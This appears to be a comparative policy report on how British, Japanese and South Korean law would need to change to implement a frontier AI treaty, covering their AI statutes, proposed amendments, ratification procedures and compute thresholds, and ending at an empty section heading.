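Westminster Brief reports that at the cyber bill's second reading in July, the Lords heard the government's general approach described as "We regulate only where we must". Ministers have also resisted attempts to turn the bill into a general law on technology. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that they rejected Lord Birt's proposal for a single cyber regulator. Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, but in November the committee of MPs still listed the lack of such powers as a gap.

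Ministers also have to think about business and access to foreign models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks responded to Narayan's October speech by warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and would suffer if their developers delayed releases there. This is a serious argument against strict rules on releases, but a much weaker one against a licence for training runs in Britain, because British customers could still use models trained elsewhere. A licence would be more likely to lead some developers to build their data centres in other countries.

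The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, puts more emphasis on international agreement. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, he called for agreement on four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
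- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

At home, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. He has also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain could sign the Manchester Compact without changing its law if the compact is a political declaration, but if it becomes a treaty, ministers will need powers they don't have to implement the first three guardrails.

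### What parliamentary committees want

*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, is the most detailed official case for a British frontier AI law. The committee found ten gaps:

1. No definition of acceptable harms and risks
2. No statutory power to obtain access to models
3. No independent verification of companies' safety claims
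4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment
5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights
9. Inadequate rules on liability and redress
10. Weak protection for whistleblowers

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the regulator could order outside checks of companies' safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service with uncontrollable risks. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

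These powers would apply during training, so the proposal is much closer than the cyber bill to what a treaty would need. But a regulator can pause a training run only if it knows about the run, and none of the ten gaps concerns a register of chips or advance notice of runs. The main duties would fall on developers of "designated high-risk systems", and a model that doesn't exist yet is hard to designate. A computing threshold would solve both problems because it applies before a run begins.

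The committee also opened a call for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. SCL reports that it wants ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, including an assessment of the options for a treaty. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a response is due around mid-January 2027.

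The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, had already called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its concern is human rights, so a bill could satisfy it fully without addressing the size of training runs.

One member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, deals more directly with the most advanced AI. It was due for its second reading on 13 November 2026. Passing that stage would have approved only the bill's general principle, with most of the parliamentary process still ahead. Bills from individual members rarely become law unless the government gives them time.

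### Ratifying a treaty

British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties in the monarch's name. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament a chance to object before they ratify:

1. The government publishes the treaty and lays it before Parliament.
2. If neither House votes against ratification within 21 sitting days, usually five or six weeks outside holidays, the government may ratify.
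3. If the Commons votes against, the government must explain why it still wants to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then object again, as often as it likes.
4. If only the Lords votes against, the government can ratify after giving its reasons.

The Commons can therefore block a treaty indefinitely, but neither House can amend one. The act doesn't guarantee a debate, and in exceptional cases a minister can ratify a treaty without waiting for the 21 days.

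None of this changes the law for companies, so British governments do not ratify a treaty until the necessary legislation is in place. Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, Parliament passed the implementing act in April 1996, and the government ratified in May. This practice kept Britain from breaching the convention. But if an AI law took as long, developers could legally train models of any size there for more than three years after Britain signed the treaty.

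### Two arms-control statutes

The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 contains most of what an AI statute would need. Anyone who makes, possesses or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life, and the offence also covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies. Companies need a licence to make or use the most dangerous chemicals. Ministers can demand the information that Britain must declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and officials may disclose confidential information only for listed purposes, including carrying out the convention.

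Under the act, the minister issues an authorisation for each international inspection. It gives the team the rights of entry and access set out in the convention's own annex, so Parliament didn't have to list them. But the minister only "may" issue the authorisation, which would let a government refuse inspectors under British law. An AI act should use "must" and set a deadline that fits the treaty's 24-hour limit for challenge inspections.

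The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 is shorter, at about a dozen sections. It implemented an agreement that gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wider access to sites and information in Britain. The act lets ministers collect the information the agency needs, gives the agency's inspectors a right of access and makes it a crime to leak what companies disclose. It can be so short because other statutes already require licences for nuclear sites and ban nuclear explosions. An AI act could copy its rules on information and access, but would also have to create a licensing system and a ban.

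Health and safety law is a better model than either act for stopping a training run within hours. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector who finds a risk of serious injury can issue a prohibition notice that stops the work immediately. The employer can appeal, but the work stays stopped unless a tribunal decides otherwise. A regulator could use the same kind of notice to stop an unlicensed training run.

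### Britain's score, and the shortest sufficient bill

British law lacks six of the eight elements and has small parts of the other two. The table describes the law at the start of December 2026, so the score excludes the cyber bill. The last column shows what the committee's proposed bill would add.

| Element | Score | Present law | The committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Absent | No statute defines a frontier training run | Designated high-risk systems and risk thresholds |
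| Prohibition | Absent | A training run of any size is lawful | Offences for harmful misuse, but no cap on training |
| Licence | Absent | Developers need no permission to train | A power to pause training, but no general duty to seek permission first |
| Declaration | Absent | Nobody has to declare runs or AI chips | Incident reports only |
| National authority | Absent | AISI has no statutory powers | A statutory regulator |
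| Inspection | Absent | Data-protection officials can examine the use of personal data, but cannot check declared computation | Access for independent evaluators, but no right of entry for treaty inspectors |
| Power to stop | Partly present | Emergency regulations only | A regulator that can pause training |
| Information sharing | Partly present | The law protects trade secrets, but gives no permission to send them to a treaty body | International cooperation as an aim |

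A bill with ten clauses could fill these gaps:

1. Definitions from the treaty, with thresholds in regulations
2. The offence and its maximum penalty, for developers and for data-centre operators who knowingly help
3. Application to British nationals and companies abroad
4. Licences, subject to any approval the treaty body must give
5. Declarations of runs, chips and large customers
6. The national authority, which is the minister or a body the minister appoints
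7. Inspection, with a duty on the minister to authorise treaty inspectors in time
8. Stop notices that take effect at once, even during an appeal
9. Permission to send information to the treaty body, and an offence of disclosing it to anyone else
10. Final provisions on regulations, appeals, the act's territory and starting date, and its application to the government itself

The last clause matters because British statutes do not usually bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless they say so. Without it, the Ministry of Defence could legally train a model above the cap. The act would also not apply automatically in Jersey, the Isle of Man or overseas territories such as Bermuda, although Britain is responsible for their international relations. The 1996 act lets the government extend its rules to such places by order, and an AI act should do the same.

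The shortest version of the sixth clause would leave everything to the minister, as the Chemical Weapons Act does. A separate regulator would need several more clauses and perhaps a year to set up, but it would be less exposed to pressure from a government that wanted to attract data centres. AISI could advise either the minister or the regulator. Making AISI itself the regulator would save time, but companies might then tell it less in voluntary tests. Those tests would still be useful for models trained abroad.

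Parliament could pass such a bill quickly if ministers wanted it. The government announced the cyber bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025, and it was still not law more than a year later. But in April 2025 both Houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, to stop the owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks from closing its blast furnaces. That act lets ministers tell a steel company how to run its plant, and enter the plant by force if the company refuses. An emergency AI act could give ministers a similar power over data centres within days. Licensing would take longer, because the government would have to write regulations and recruit inspectors before it could process applications.

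## Japan's framework law without penalties

Unlike Britain, Japan has a statute on AI, the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 28 May 2025. It is a framework law that sets aims and creates institutions but gives the government no power to punish developers. In November 2026 a government panel outlined an amendment that would add penalties. They would apply to AI services with users in Japan, but probably not to training.

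### The Act, article by article

The Act's stated purpose is to promote the research, development and use of AI. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), Article 2 covers technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. That includes both a shop's sales-forecasting software and the largest language model, because the definition has no computing threshold to separate them.

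The Act's only direct duty on companies is in Article 7, which requires any business that develops, provides or uses AI to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes this as a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate". The official translation uses that softer wording for universities and research institutes, in Article 6, but "must cooperate" for businesses. The difference matters little in practice because the Act has no penalty for either group.

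A minister probably could not impose a licensing scheme on companies by announcing it as one of these measures and demanding their cooperation. Under Japan's Cabinet Act, a cabinet order cannot impose duties or restrict rights unless a statute authorises it, and Article 28 of the AI Promotion Act authorises cabinet orders only on the AI Strategic Headquarters.

Articles 19 to 28 create the Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet under the Prime Minister. It drafts the AI Basic Plan that Article 18 requires and coordinates policy between ministries. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies. It can also ask private companies for help when it finds this particularly necessary, but the Act gives it no power to compel them.

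A country can have an AI statute without a binding frontier rule. Article 7 has the force of law and applies to developers, but it sets no threshold for the size of a training run and carries no penalty.

### Advice and public naming

Article 16 requires the government to study AI trends and analyse cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights. The government can then give developers guidance and advice, or "take other necessary measures". Japanese ministries have long steered industries this way, and companies often comply because they will need the same ministry's goodwill later. But companies are legally free to refuse, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 forbids officials to treat a company unfavourably for not following their guidance.

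The government may also be able to publish the names of businesses that break their obligations. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, says it can. FPF attributes this expectation to Japanese news reports and suggests that the damage to a company's reputation could be a powerful deterrent in Japan. The Act doesn't mention naming, so the power would have to come from the phrase about other necessary measures.

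Publicly naming a company would work best if it sells to consumers in Japan. A foreign developer that only rented Japanese chips would have few customers there to lose.

A government working group acknowledged in November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with studies under Article 16, according to the Japanese news report *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The group did not identify the businesses or the studies.

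### The guidelines and the Second Basic Plan

The Headquarters adopted guidelines on the appropriate research, development and use of AI on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet approved the first Basic Plan four days later. Article 13 requires the government to write such guidelines but doesn't require anyone to follow them.

The government can use its purchasing to encourage companies to meet some of its expectations. Law.asia describes a check sheet that rates companies selling AI to ministries on their governance, data handling, output quality and risk management. This gives companies that want government contracts a reason to do well in those areas, but it doesn't put pressure on developers that don't sell to the state.

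*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, July 2026) is mostly about getting more people to use AI, and it repeats the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It also discusses "highly capable frontier AI" several times, both as a tool and as a danger. Ministries are to use these models to search for weaknesses in critical government systems, and to prepare for attackers who do the same.

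The plan gives much of the technical work to Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2024. The institute is to evaluate frontier models with national security in mind and collect information about vulnerabilities and incidents. The plan promises to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute by recruiting technical staff and building better testing facilities. The plan also aims to have ministries change their rules based on the institute's results. But like its British counterpart, the institute has no legal right to obtain an unreleased model.

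The plan also directs the Cabinet Office to carry out Article 16 studies more quickly and to review the AI Act "proactively and continuously". The Act already required a review but set no deadline. The plan gave officials a reason to start the review at once, and they started it three months later.

### The amendment proposed in autumn 2026

A Cabinet Office working group first met on 28 October and produced an outline on 18 November. A government panel presented the outline of a draft bill on 27 November. The bill would go to the Diet's 2027 ordinary session after a public consultation, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

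Providers of the most capable AI services would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would also have to report serious harm, or a specific risk of it, to the government. The panel has not chosen a deadline for these reports, but it cites the 15-day deadline in California's law and the 72-hour deadlines in New York's and Illinois's.

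The government would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government could issue an order. Only a company that disobeyed the order or refused a demand for information would face a penalty. Infobae reports that the newspaper Nikkei put the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $627,000, although the official text gives no figure. A fine of that size would be less than half a per cent of the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

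The amendment's scope is a bigger problem for a treaty than its fines. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group considers it inappropriate to regulate AI development itself. It would regulate only companies whose services have a certain level of use in Japan. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* describes a threshold number of users, which the panel has yet to set. Training computation might help to decide which services count as highly capable, so Japan could soon have a FLOP threshold in its rules. But a company could train a model of any size in Japan without permission. If it kept the model for internal use or sold it only abroad, the amendment would probably not apply to it.

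The panel has left open whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises. Any such power would come with limits and protection for trade secrets.

Six companies gave evidence to the working group on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers. SB Intuitions, which develops language models for the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, wanted the same rules to apply to foreign services. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release. This would rule out the kind of licence that both model treaties require, and the outline does not include one.

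### Developers and chips in Japan

Japan's developers include NTT, SB Intuitions, Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, but none competes at the frontier. Watanabe (2025), in *AIの現状と課題*, says that Japan is struggling to compete in building ever larger models, partly because it lacks investment, skilled staff and training data. He sees more promise in small but capable models and in systems that learn local languages and customs.

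Even so, a strict treaty would affect Japanese developers. In 2024 a subsidiary of Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft would have banned the run, although the compute was less than an eighth of the European Union's threshold and about an eightieth of California's.

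Japan's chips could support much larger runs. ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer that a national research institute opened in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At 40 per cent of that speed, the whole machine would take:

- a little over an hour to reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP
- less than five days to reach its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP
- about seven weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP
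- about 15 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP

A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would need a faster procedure than a recommendation followed by an order, because a training run could finish before the company had to reply to the recommendation.

A public institute owns ABCI, so the government could refuse to let anyone use it for a prohibited run. The government has no such control over private data centres. SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google also operate data centres in Japan. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) include a forecast that annual investment in data centres and other AI infrastructure will rise from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. Japan may therefore become an important host for foreign developers even if its own developers never catch up.

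### The case for soft law

Supporters of Japan's approach argue that detailed rules written in advance soon go out of date and may hold back useful work. Guidelines are much quicker to write and revise. The Headquarters adopted its guidelines less than four months after the Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*.

This is a good argument against putting technical details in a statute, but a weak one against having a licensing law. Article 73 of Japan's constitution allows penalties in a cabinet order if a statute authorises them. The Diet could therefore let the cabinet set the FLOP threshold.

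Supporters also expect cooperation to work better than compulsion. Companies know more about their models than officials do, and may share less if an admission could lead to a fine. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) proposed relying mainly on voluntary action, with only the minimum necessary binding law. An expert panel agreed in December 2024, and wanted legal rules only where the government could not expect companies to deal with a problem voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024).

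By that test, a treaty's training cap needs a law, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on chips can't be expected to leave them idle while competitors elsewhere keep training. 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024), legal advisers to the ruling party, had already asked in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* whether frontier models needed legal regulation as an exception, and noted that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards it.

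The last argument is that Japan has few frontier developers to regulate. The country ranked twelfth in private AI investment in Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, according to FPF, and ministers worried more about falling behind than about dangerous Japanese models. Without a treaty, this was a reasonable basis for a light law. But a treaty party is responsible for every run on its territory, including those by foreign companies renting chips there. With so few developers, licensing would also be cheaper, because the authority would receive only a few applications a year.

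### How Japan joins a treaty

Under Article 73 of the constitution, the cabinet concludes treaties but must obtain the Diet's approval, normally in advance. If the two houses disagree, or the upper house does not decide within 30 days, the lower house's decision stands. Article 98 requires Japan to observe its treaties faithfully, and Japanese lawyers generally rank them above ordinary statutes.

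The constitution doesn't say which international agreements count as treaties for this purpose. Masayoshi Ohira, then foreign minister, gave the government's answer in February 1974. The Diet must approve an agreement if:

- it requires new legislation, or requires Japan to keep existing legislation;
- it commits Japan to spending that the Diet has not already authorised; or
- it is politically important enough to need ratification.

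The cabinet can conclude some agreements by itself, but a frontier AI treaty would need the Diet's approval because it would require new legislation, even if ministers described it as a technical arrangement. A non-binding declaration would not need the Diet's approval.

Like Britain, Japan normally passes any implementing law before it ratifies a treaty, and officials closely check the treaty's duties against domestic law. This can delay ratification for years. The Diet approved the UN convention against organised crime in 2003, but Japan did not join until July 2017, because bills to create the conspiracy offence that the government thought it needed to join kept failing. The Diet passed one in June 2017, after years of objections that the offence threatened civil liberties. A ban on publishing AI research could face similar opposition.

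### The laws of spring 1995

On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Japan promulgated its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention 16 days later, on 5 April, and ratified the convention on 15 September.

Those 16 days understate how long Japan needs to write a licensing law. Officials had been preparing to ratify the convention since Japan signed it in January 1993. The statute took a little over two years from signature, about a year less than Britain's. The attack probably helped it through the Diet, but the ministries had already done the slow preparatory work.

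Japan's 1995 sarin law is a better guide to what the country can do in an emergency. Japan promulgated the short act on 21 April, 32 days after the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. It bans making, possessing or releasing sarin and similar substances. A ban on training AI models above a fixed threshold could be just as short.

The first 1995 statute would be a better model for rules on licences and inspections, which take longer to draft. It bans chemical weapons, requires permission to make the most dangerous chemicals, makes companies report on other chemicals, and gives international inspectors access to sites.

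### Japan's score, and the shorter route

The score covers the law in force at the start of December 2026. The last column shows what the November outline would add.

| Element | Score | Present law | The proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Absent | Covers AI in general, with no mention of training runs | Highly capable services used in Japan |
| Prohibition | Absent | A training run of any size is lawful | Penalties only for disobeying orders or refusing information |
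| Licence | Absent | Developers need no permission to train | None |
| Declaration | Absent | The government can ask for information, but companies can refuse | Reports of serious harm and answers to official questions, but no register of runs or chips |
| National authority | Partly present | The AI Strategic Headquarters, which has no functions over frontier training | Power to issue orders, and a larger role for the AI Safety Institute |
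| Inspection | Absent | No right to enter data centres to check training | Undecided |
| Power to stop | Absent | Officials can only advise a developer to stop | Orders on a service's safety, which may not extend to training |
| Information sharing | Partly present | Officials have a duty of secrecy, but no permission to send secrets to a treaty body | Protection for trade secrets |

Amending the AI Promotion Act may not be the quicker way to fill these gaps, because the bill already on its way to the Diet will probably be finished before any treaty text exists. Apart from the Headquarters, the Act also contains very little that a licensing system could use. The Diet would have to add nearly all the definitions, offences, licences and inspection powers to a law meant to promote AI, and supporters of the present approach would have reason to resist each addition.

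A separate implementing law would therefore be the shorter route. The government could send it to the Diet with the treaty, so that members could consider the duties and the means of carrying them out together. The industry ministry, which administers the 1995 chemical weapons statute, has the most relevant experience with licences and international inspections. But the Second Basic Plan also makes it responsible for bringing data centres to Japan, so the Cabinet Office might be more independent.

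The 2027 amendment could still save time if it let the government demand information about large training runs and chip clusters, even for models with no users in Japan. Officials could then start compiling a register before a treaty required one.

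## South Korea's safety duties above a computing threshold

South Korea already has the kind of computing threshold that Japan might adopt. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But developers don't need the government's permission to train them. South Korea is a useful comparison for countries with no binding frontier rule because it shows how much a treaty would still require of a country that has one.

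South Korea's National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024. Most of it deals with ordinary AI products or promoting the industry. For instance, companies must label realistic fake videos and have extra duties when they use AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medical devices. The broadcaster SBS reports that the Act applies to about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies. Only the duties in Article 32 depend on the scale of training.

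### Three conditions, all required

Article 32 sets out the safety duty, and Article 24 of a presidential decree defines which AI it covers. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, the AI must meet three conditions:

1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, counting all training together.
2. It uses cutting-edge technology.
3. It is likely to have wide and significant effects on people's basic rights.

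The ministry gave the same three conditions the day before the Act took effect, as ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026) reports.

Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, is almost certainly wrong to claim in *Republic of Korea* that the decree contains only starting dates, a repeal and transitional rules for a government committee, and that the government dropped the safety provisions it had announced. Every article the tracker cites comes from the supplementary provisions, which Korean decrees place after the main text. Shin & Kim cite main articles numbered up to 29. According to their *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a later amendment added provisions to existing Articles 2, 15 and 16, so the decree must already have had a full main text.

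A developer can calculate whether it meets the first condition. The ministry's draft guidelines offered several methods, including a theoretical estimate, a statistical one and records from the hardware, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A treaty body could check the result against a data centre's logs. The other two conditions call for judgement, so a company could accept that it had passed 10²⁶ FLOP and still argue that its model wasn't cutting-edge or wouldn't affect many people. For the same reason, two countries applying the same words could easily regulate different models.

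### What a developer must do

A company whose AI meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the risks throughout the AI's life. The company must also run a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both efforts to the Minister of Science and ICT.

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice with more detailed rules. Under the draft, according to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. It would then report its first response within seven days, and the cause, the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days. BSA, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objects that the draft is unclear about whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident or when it confirms one.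 BSA also considers 15 days too short to establish a cause.

The 24-hour deadline would suit a treaty better than BSA's alternative of waiting for confirmation. The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern, but a company might take weeks to confirm what had happened.

Article 32 is less useful before or during a training run, because it depends on computation already used. Read literally, it imposes no duty on a developer until the total reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would cross the threshold after 29 days, with about three days of training left. A careful company would assess the risks before it started, but the ministry would have trouble showing that the law required this.

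### Does any model meet the standard?

In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry said that no AI in the country or abroad fell under the safety duty. According to ZDNet Korea, Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, called the duty a precaution for much more powerful future systems, and Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said it was meant for superintelligence that even the leading developers had not reached and that no such AI at around 10²⁶ FLOP existed yet.

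If Ryu meant that no developer had used that much computation, he was probably wrong. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. The ministry's position makes more sense if it thought that existing models did not meet the second or third condition. In that case, the threshold matters much less than it appears to, because officials can exempt a model above it by deciding that its likely effects are too small.

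Developers have released far more capable models since January, so the ministry may need to revise its answer. The ministry said it would consider computation, the level of technology and other conditions together. In August, BSA still described the safety duty as one that companies would have to prepare for.

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect, mainly to promote AI, though some changes were not due to start until July. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists an amending act of 20 January 2026, which added articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of AI services. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* reports that the government approved matching changes to the decree. None of the changes Shin & Kim describes affects the safety threshold.

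### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40, the ministry can demand documents and send officials to a company's premises if it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. BSA argued in December 2025 that a complaint alone should not be enough to start an investigation, and that officials should need court approval for an on-site inspection. Court approval would be a reasonable safeguard for companies, as long as it came within the treaty's time limit for challenge inspections.

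If officials find a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, according to the law firm Cooley. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. A company that neglects its duties under Article 32 would be fined only after disobeying an order. Cooley also lists refusing an inspection as grounds for a fine.

At $2 an hour per chip, a company renting 100,000 H100s spends $21,000 about every six minutes. The fine itself would hardly influence a developer's decision to obey, though it might still do so to keep its reputation or its Korean customers.

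### Foreign developers

The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects users or the market in South Korea. A foreign AI company with no address or place of business there must appoint a local representative if it meets any of these conditions:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million);
- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $7 million);
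- it had more than 1 million daily users in South Korea, on average, over the last three months of the previous year; or
- the ministry has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The representative submits the company's safety results under Article 32, and failing to appoint one can lead to the same 30-million-won fine. BSA objected to the test based on worldwide revenue. That test covers companies with little Korean business, but it is useful for a treaty because a large developer could train in South Korea without selling much there. It would miss a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue or users yet.

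A local representative gives officials someone to contact and fine, but they would still need American help to get access to a data centre in Texas.

### What the grace period suspends

The ministry promised not to enforce the Act fully for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Accounts differ on what it suspended. Cooley mentions only fines, as does MLex's *South Korea unveils draft AI decree*, which describes an earlier stage of the plan. Shin & Kim report that the grace period also covers investigations and corrective orders. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, describes investigations and fines as generally deferred.

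The broader account is right because it matches the ministry's statement in January that officials would investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or grave human rights violations. The duties have still applied since the law took effect, so a developer that ignored Article 32 in 2026 would be breaking the law with little risk of punishment.

A treaty party could not safely copy this arrangement. If a treaty required South Korea to stop unlicensed runs from a certain date, and a ministry promised to wait another year before enforcing the ban, the country would be in breach as soon as a company began an unlicensed run.

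### Three hypothetical cases

Shin & Kim define an AI developer under the Act as someone who "develops and provides AI". A laboratory that trained a model in Seoul but never offered it to anyone could argue that it provided nothing and so owed no duties.

The argument is weaker for a company that sells other AI products, because it is already an AI business under the Act. In addition, the rules on notifying users exempt AI that a company uses only internally. The drafters would hardly have needed that exemption if the Act never covered internal use, and Shin & Kim mention no similar exemption from Article 32. The ministry therefore has a fair case against an established developer with a secret model, but a weak one against a laboratory with no products.

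Article 32 applies to AI businesses, and a company that only rents out chips isn't one. If such a company rents a South Korean data centre to a foreign developer, it doesn't have to declare its chips, identify its customers or report a large training run. The developer may have duties of its own if it serves Korean users. If it trains in South Korea but sells only in other countries, it is much less certain that the Act applies.

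South Korea has a separate special act intended to get AI data centres built. 박 (2026) reports in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* that planned rules would exempt sites outside the Seoul region with contracted power of 50 megawatts or less from a grid-impact assessment. The rules would also combine permits and set out how to designate special zones.

A 50-megawatt site might run about 30,000 H100s after allowing for cooling. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day and South Korea's threshold in a little over three months. The government could require each operator that applies for these benefits to list its chips and large customers. That would cover many new sites, but a treaty would also require declarations from operators that never applied.

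Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold. The company would have no duties under Article 32, although it would have used 99 times as much computation as the MIRI draft allows. More efficient training would let later models below the threshold match the capabilities of today's models above it.

Further training could make the model subject to the law. Under the draft notice, fine-tuning counts towards the total, so another 10²⁴ FLOP would bring the total to 10²⁶. This rule stops developers from avoiding the duties by splitting training into several runs.

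BSA points out that a company that fine-tunes another developer's model takes on the duties for the model's whole life if its changes are "substantial", a term the draft doesn't define. That company may know very little about how the original developer trained the model, yet the original developer would have no duties. BSA would limit the second company's duties to the risks it created itself. A treaty law should accept that limit but also require the original developer to hand over its safety records. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible for the first 99 per cent of the training.

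### Consent to a treaty

Under South Korea's constitution, the president concludes and ratifies treaties after the cabinet has discussed them. Article 60 requires the National Assembly's consent for some treaties, including those that restrict sovereignty, impose a major financial burden or concern matters for legislation. A frontier AI treaty would need consent because it would require new criminal offences, and probably also because it would give foreign inspectors a right of entry. The Assembly decides by a majority of members present, and more than half of all members must attend.

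Article 6 of South Korea's constitution gives a properly concluded and promulgated treaty the same effect as domestic law. In 2005, the Supreme Court struck down a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce in school meals because it conflicted with world trade rules. But a treaty clause requiring each party to prohibit certain training would not be self-executing, so South Korea would still need a statute. Because a treaty ranks equally with ordinary statutes, a court might apply a later AI statute that conflicted with it, but the country would still be bound internationally.

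South Korea signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, passed a law to implement it in August 1996, and only then ratified it, on 28 April 1997, the day before it took effect. Like Japan's law, South Korea's combines a ban with permits, reports and international inspections, so the National Assembly would have a Korean model for implementing an AI treaty.

The timing of the AI Basic Act is less encouraging. Its grace period will end, at the earliest, more than two years after the Assembly's vote, even though the law requires no licences.

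### South Korea's score

South Korean law has parts of six elements and lacks the other two, while British and Japanese law each have parts of only two. The table covers the law at the start of December 2026, including provisions the ministry has chosen not to enforce yet.

| Element | Score | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Partly present | A computing threshold in a decree, with two vaguer conditions and doubts about models that nobody offers to users |
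| Prohibition | Absent | A training run of any size is lawful |
| Licence | Absent | Developers submit safety results but need no permission |
| Declaration | Partly present | Developers above the threshold report, but data-centre operators declare no chips |
| National authority | Partly present | The ministry oversees Article 32 but has no licensing or treaty functions |
| Inspection | Partly present | National officials only, after a suspected breach or a complaint |
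| Power to stop | Partly present | Orders to end a breach, but training is not a breach in itself |
| Information sharing | Partly present | Officials have duties of secrecy but no permission to send secrets to a treaty body |

The ministry would also need many more experts. South Korea has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024, before the Act became law, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. But 박 (2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won (about $21 million) on AI safety and trust next year, compared with more than 6 trillion won on performance and infrastructure.

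### The amendments a treaty would require

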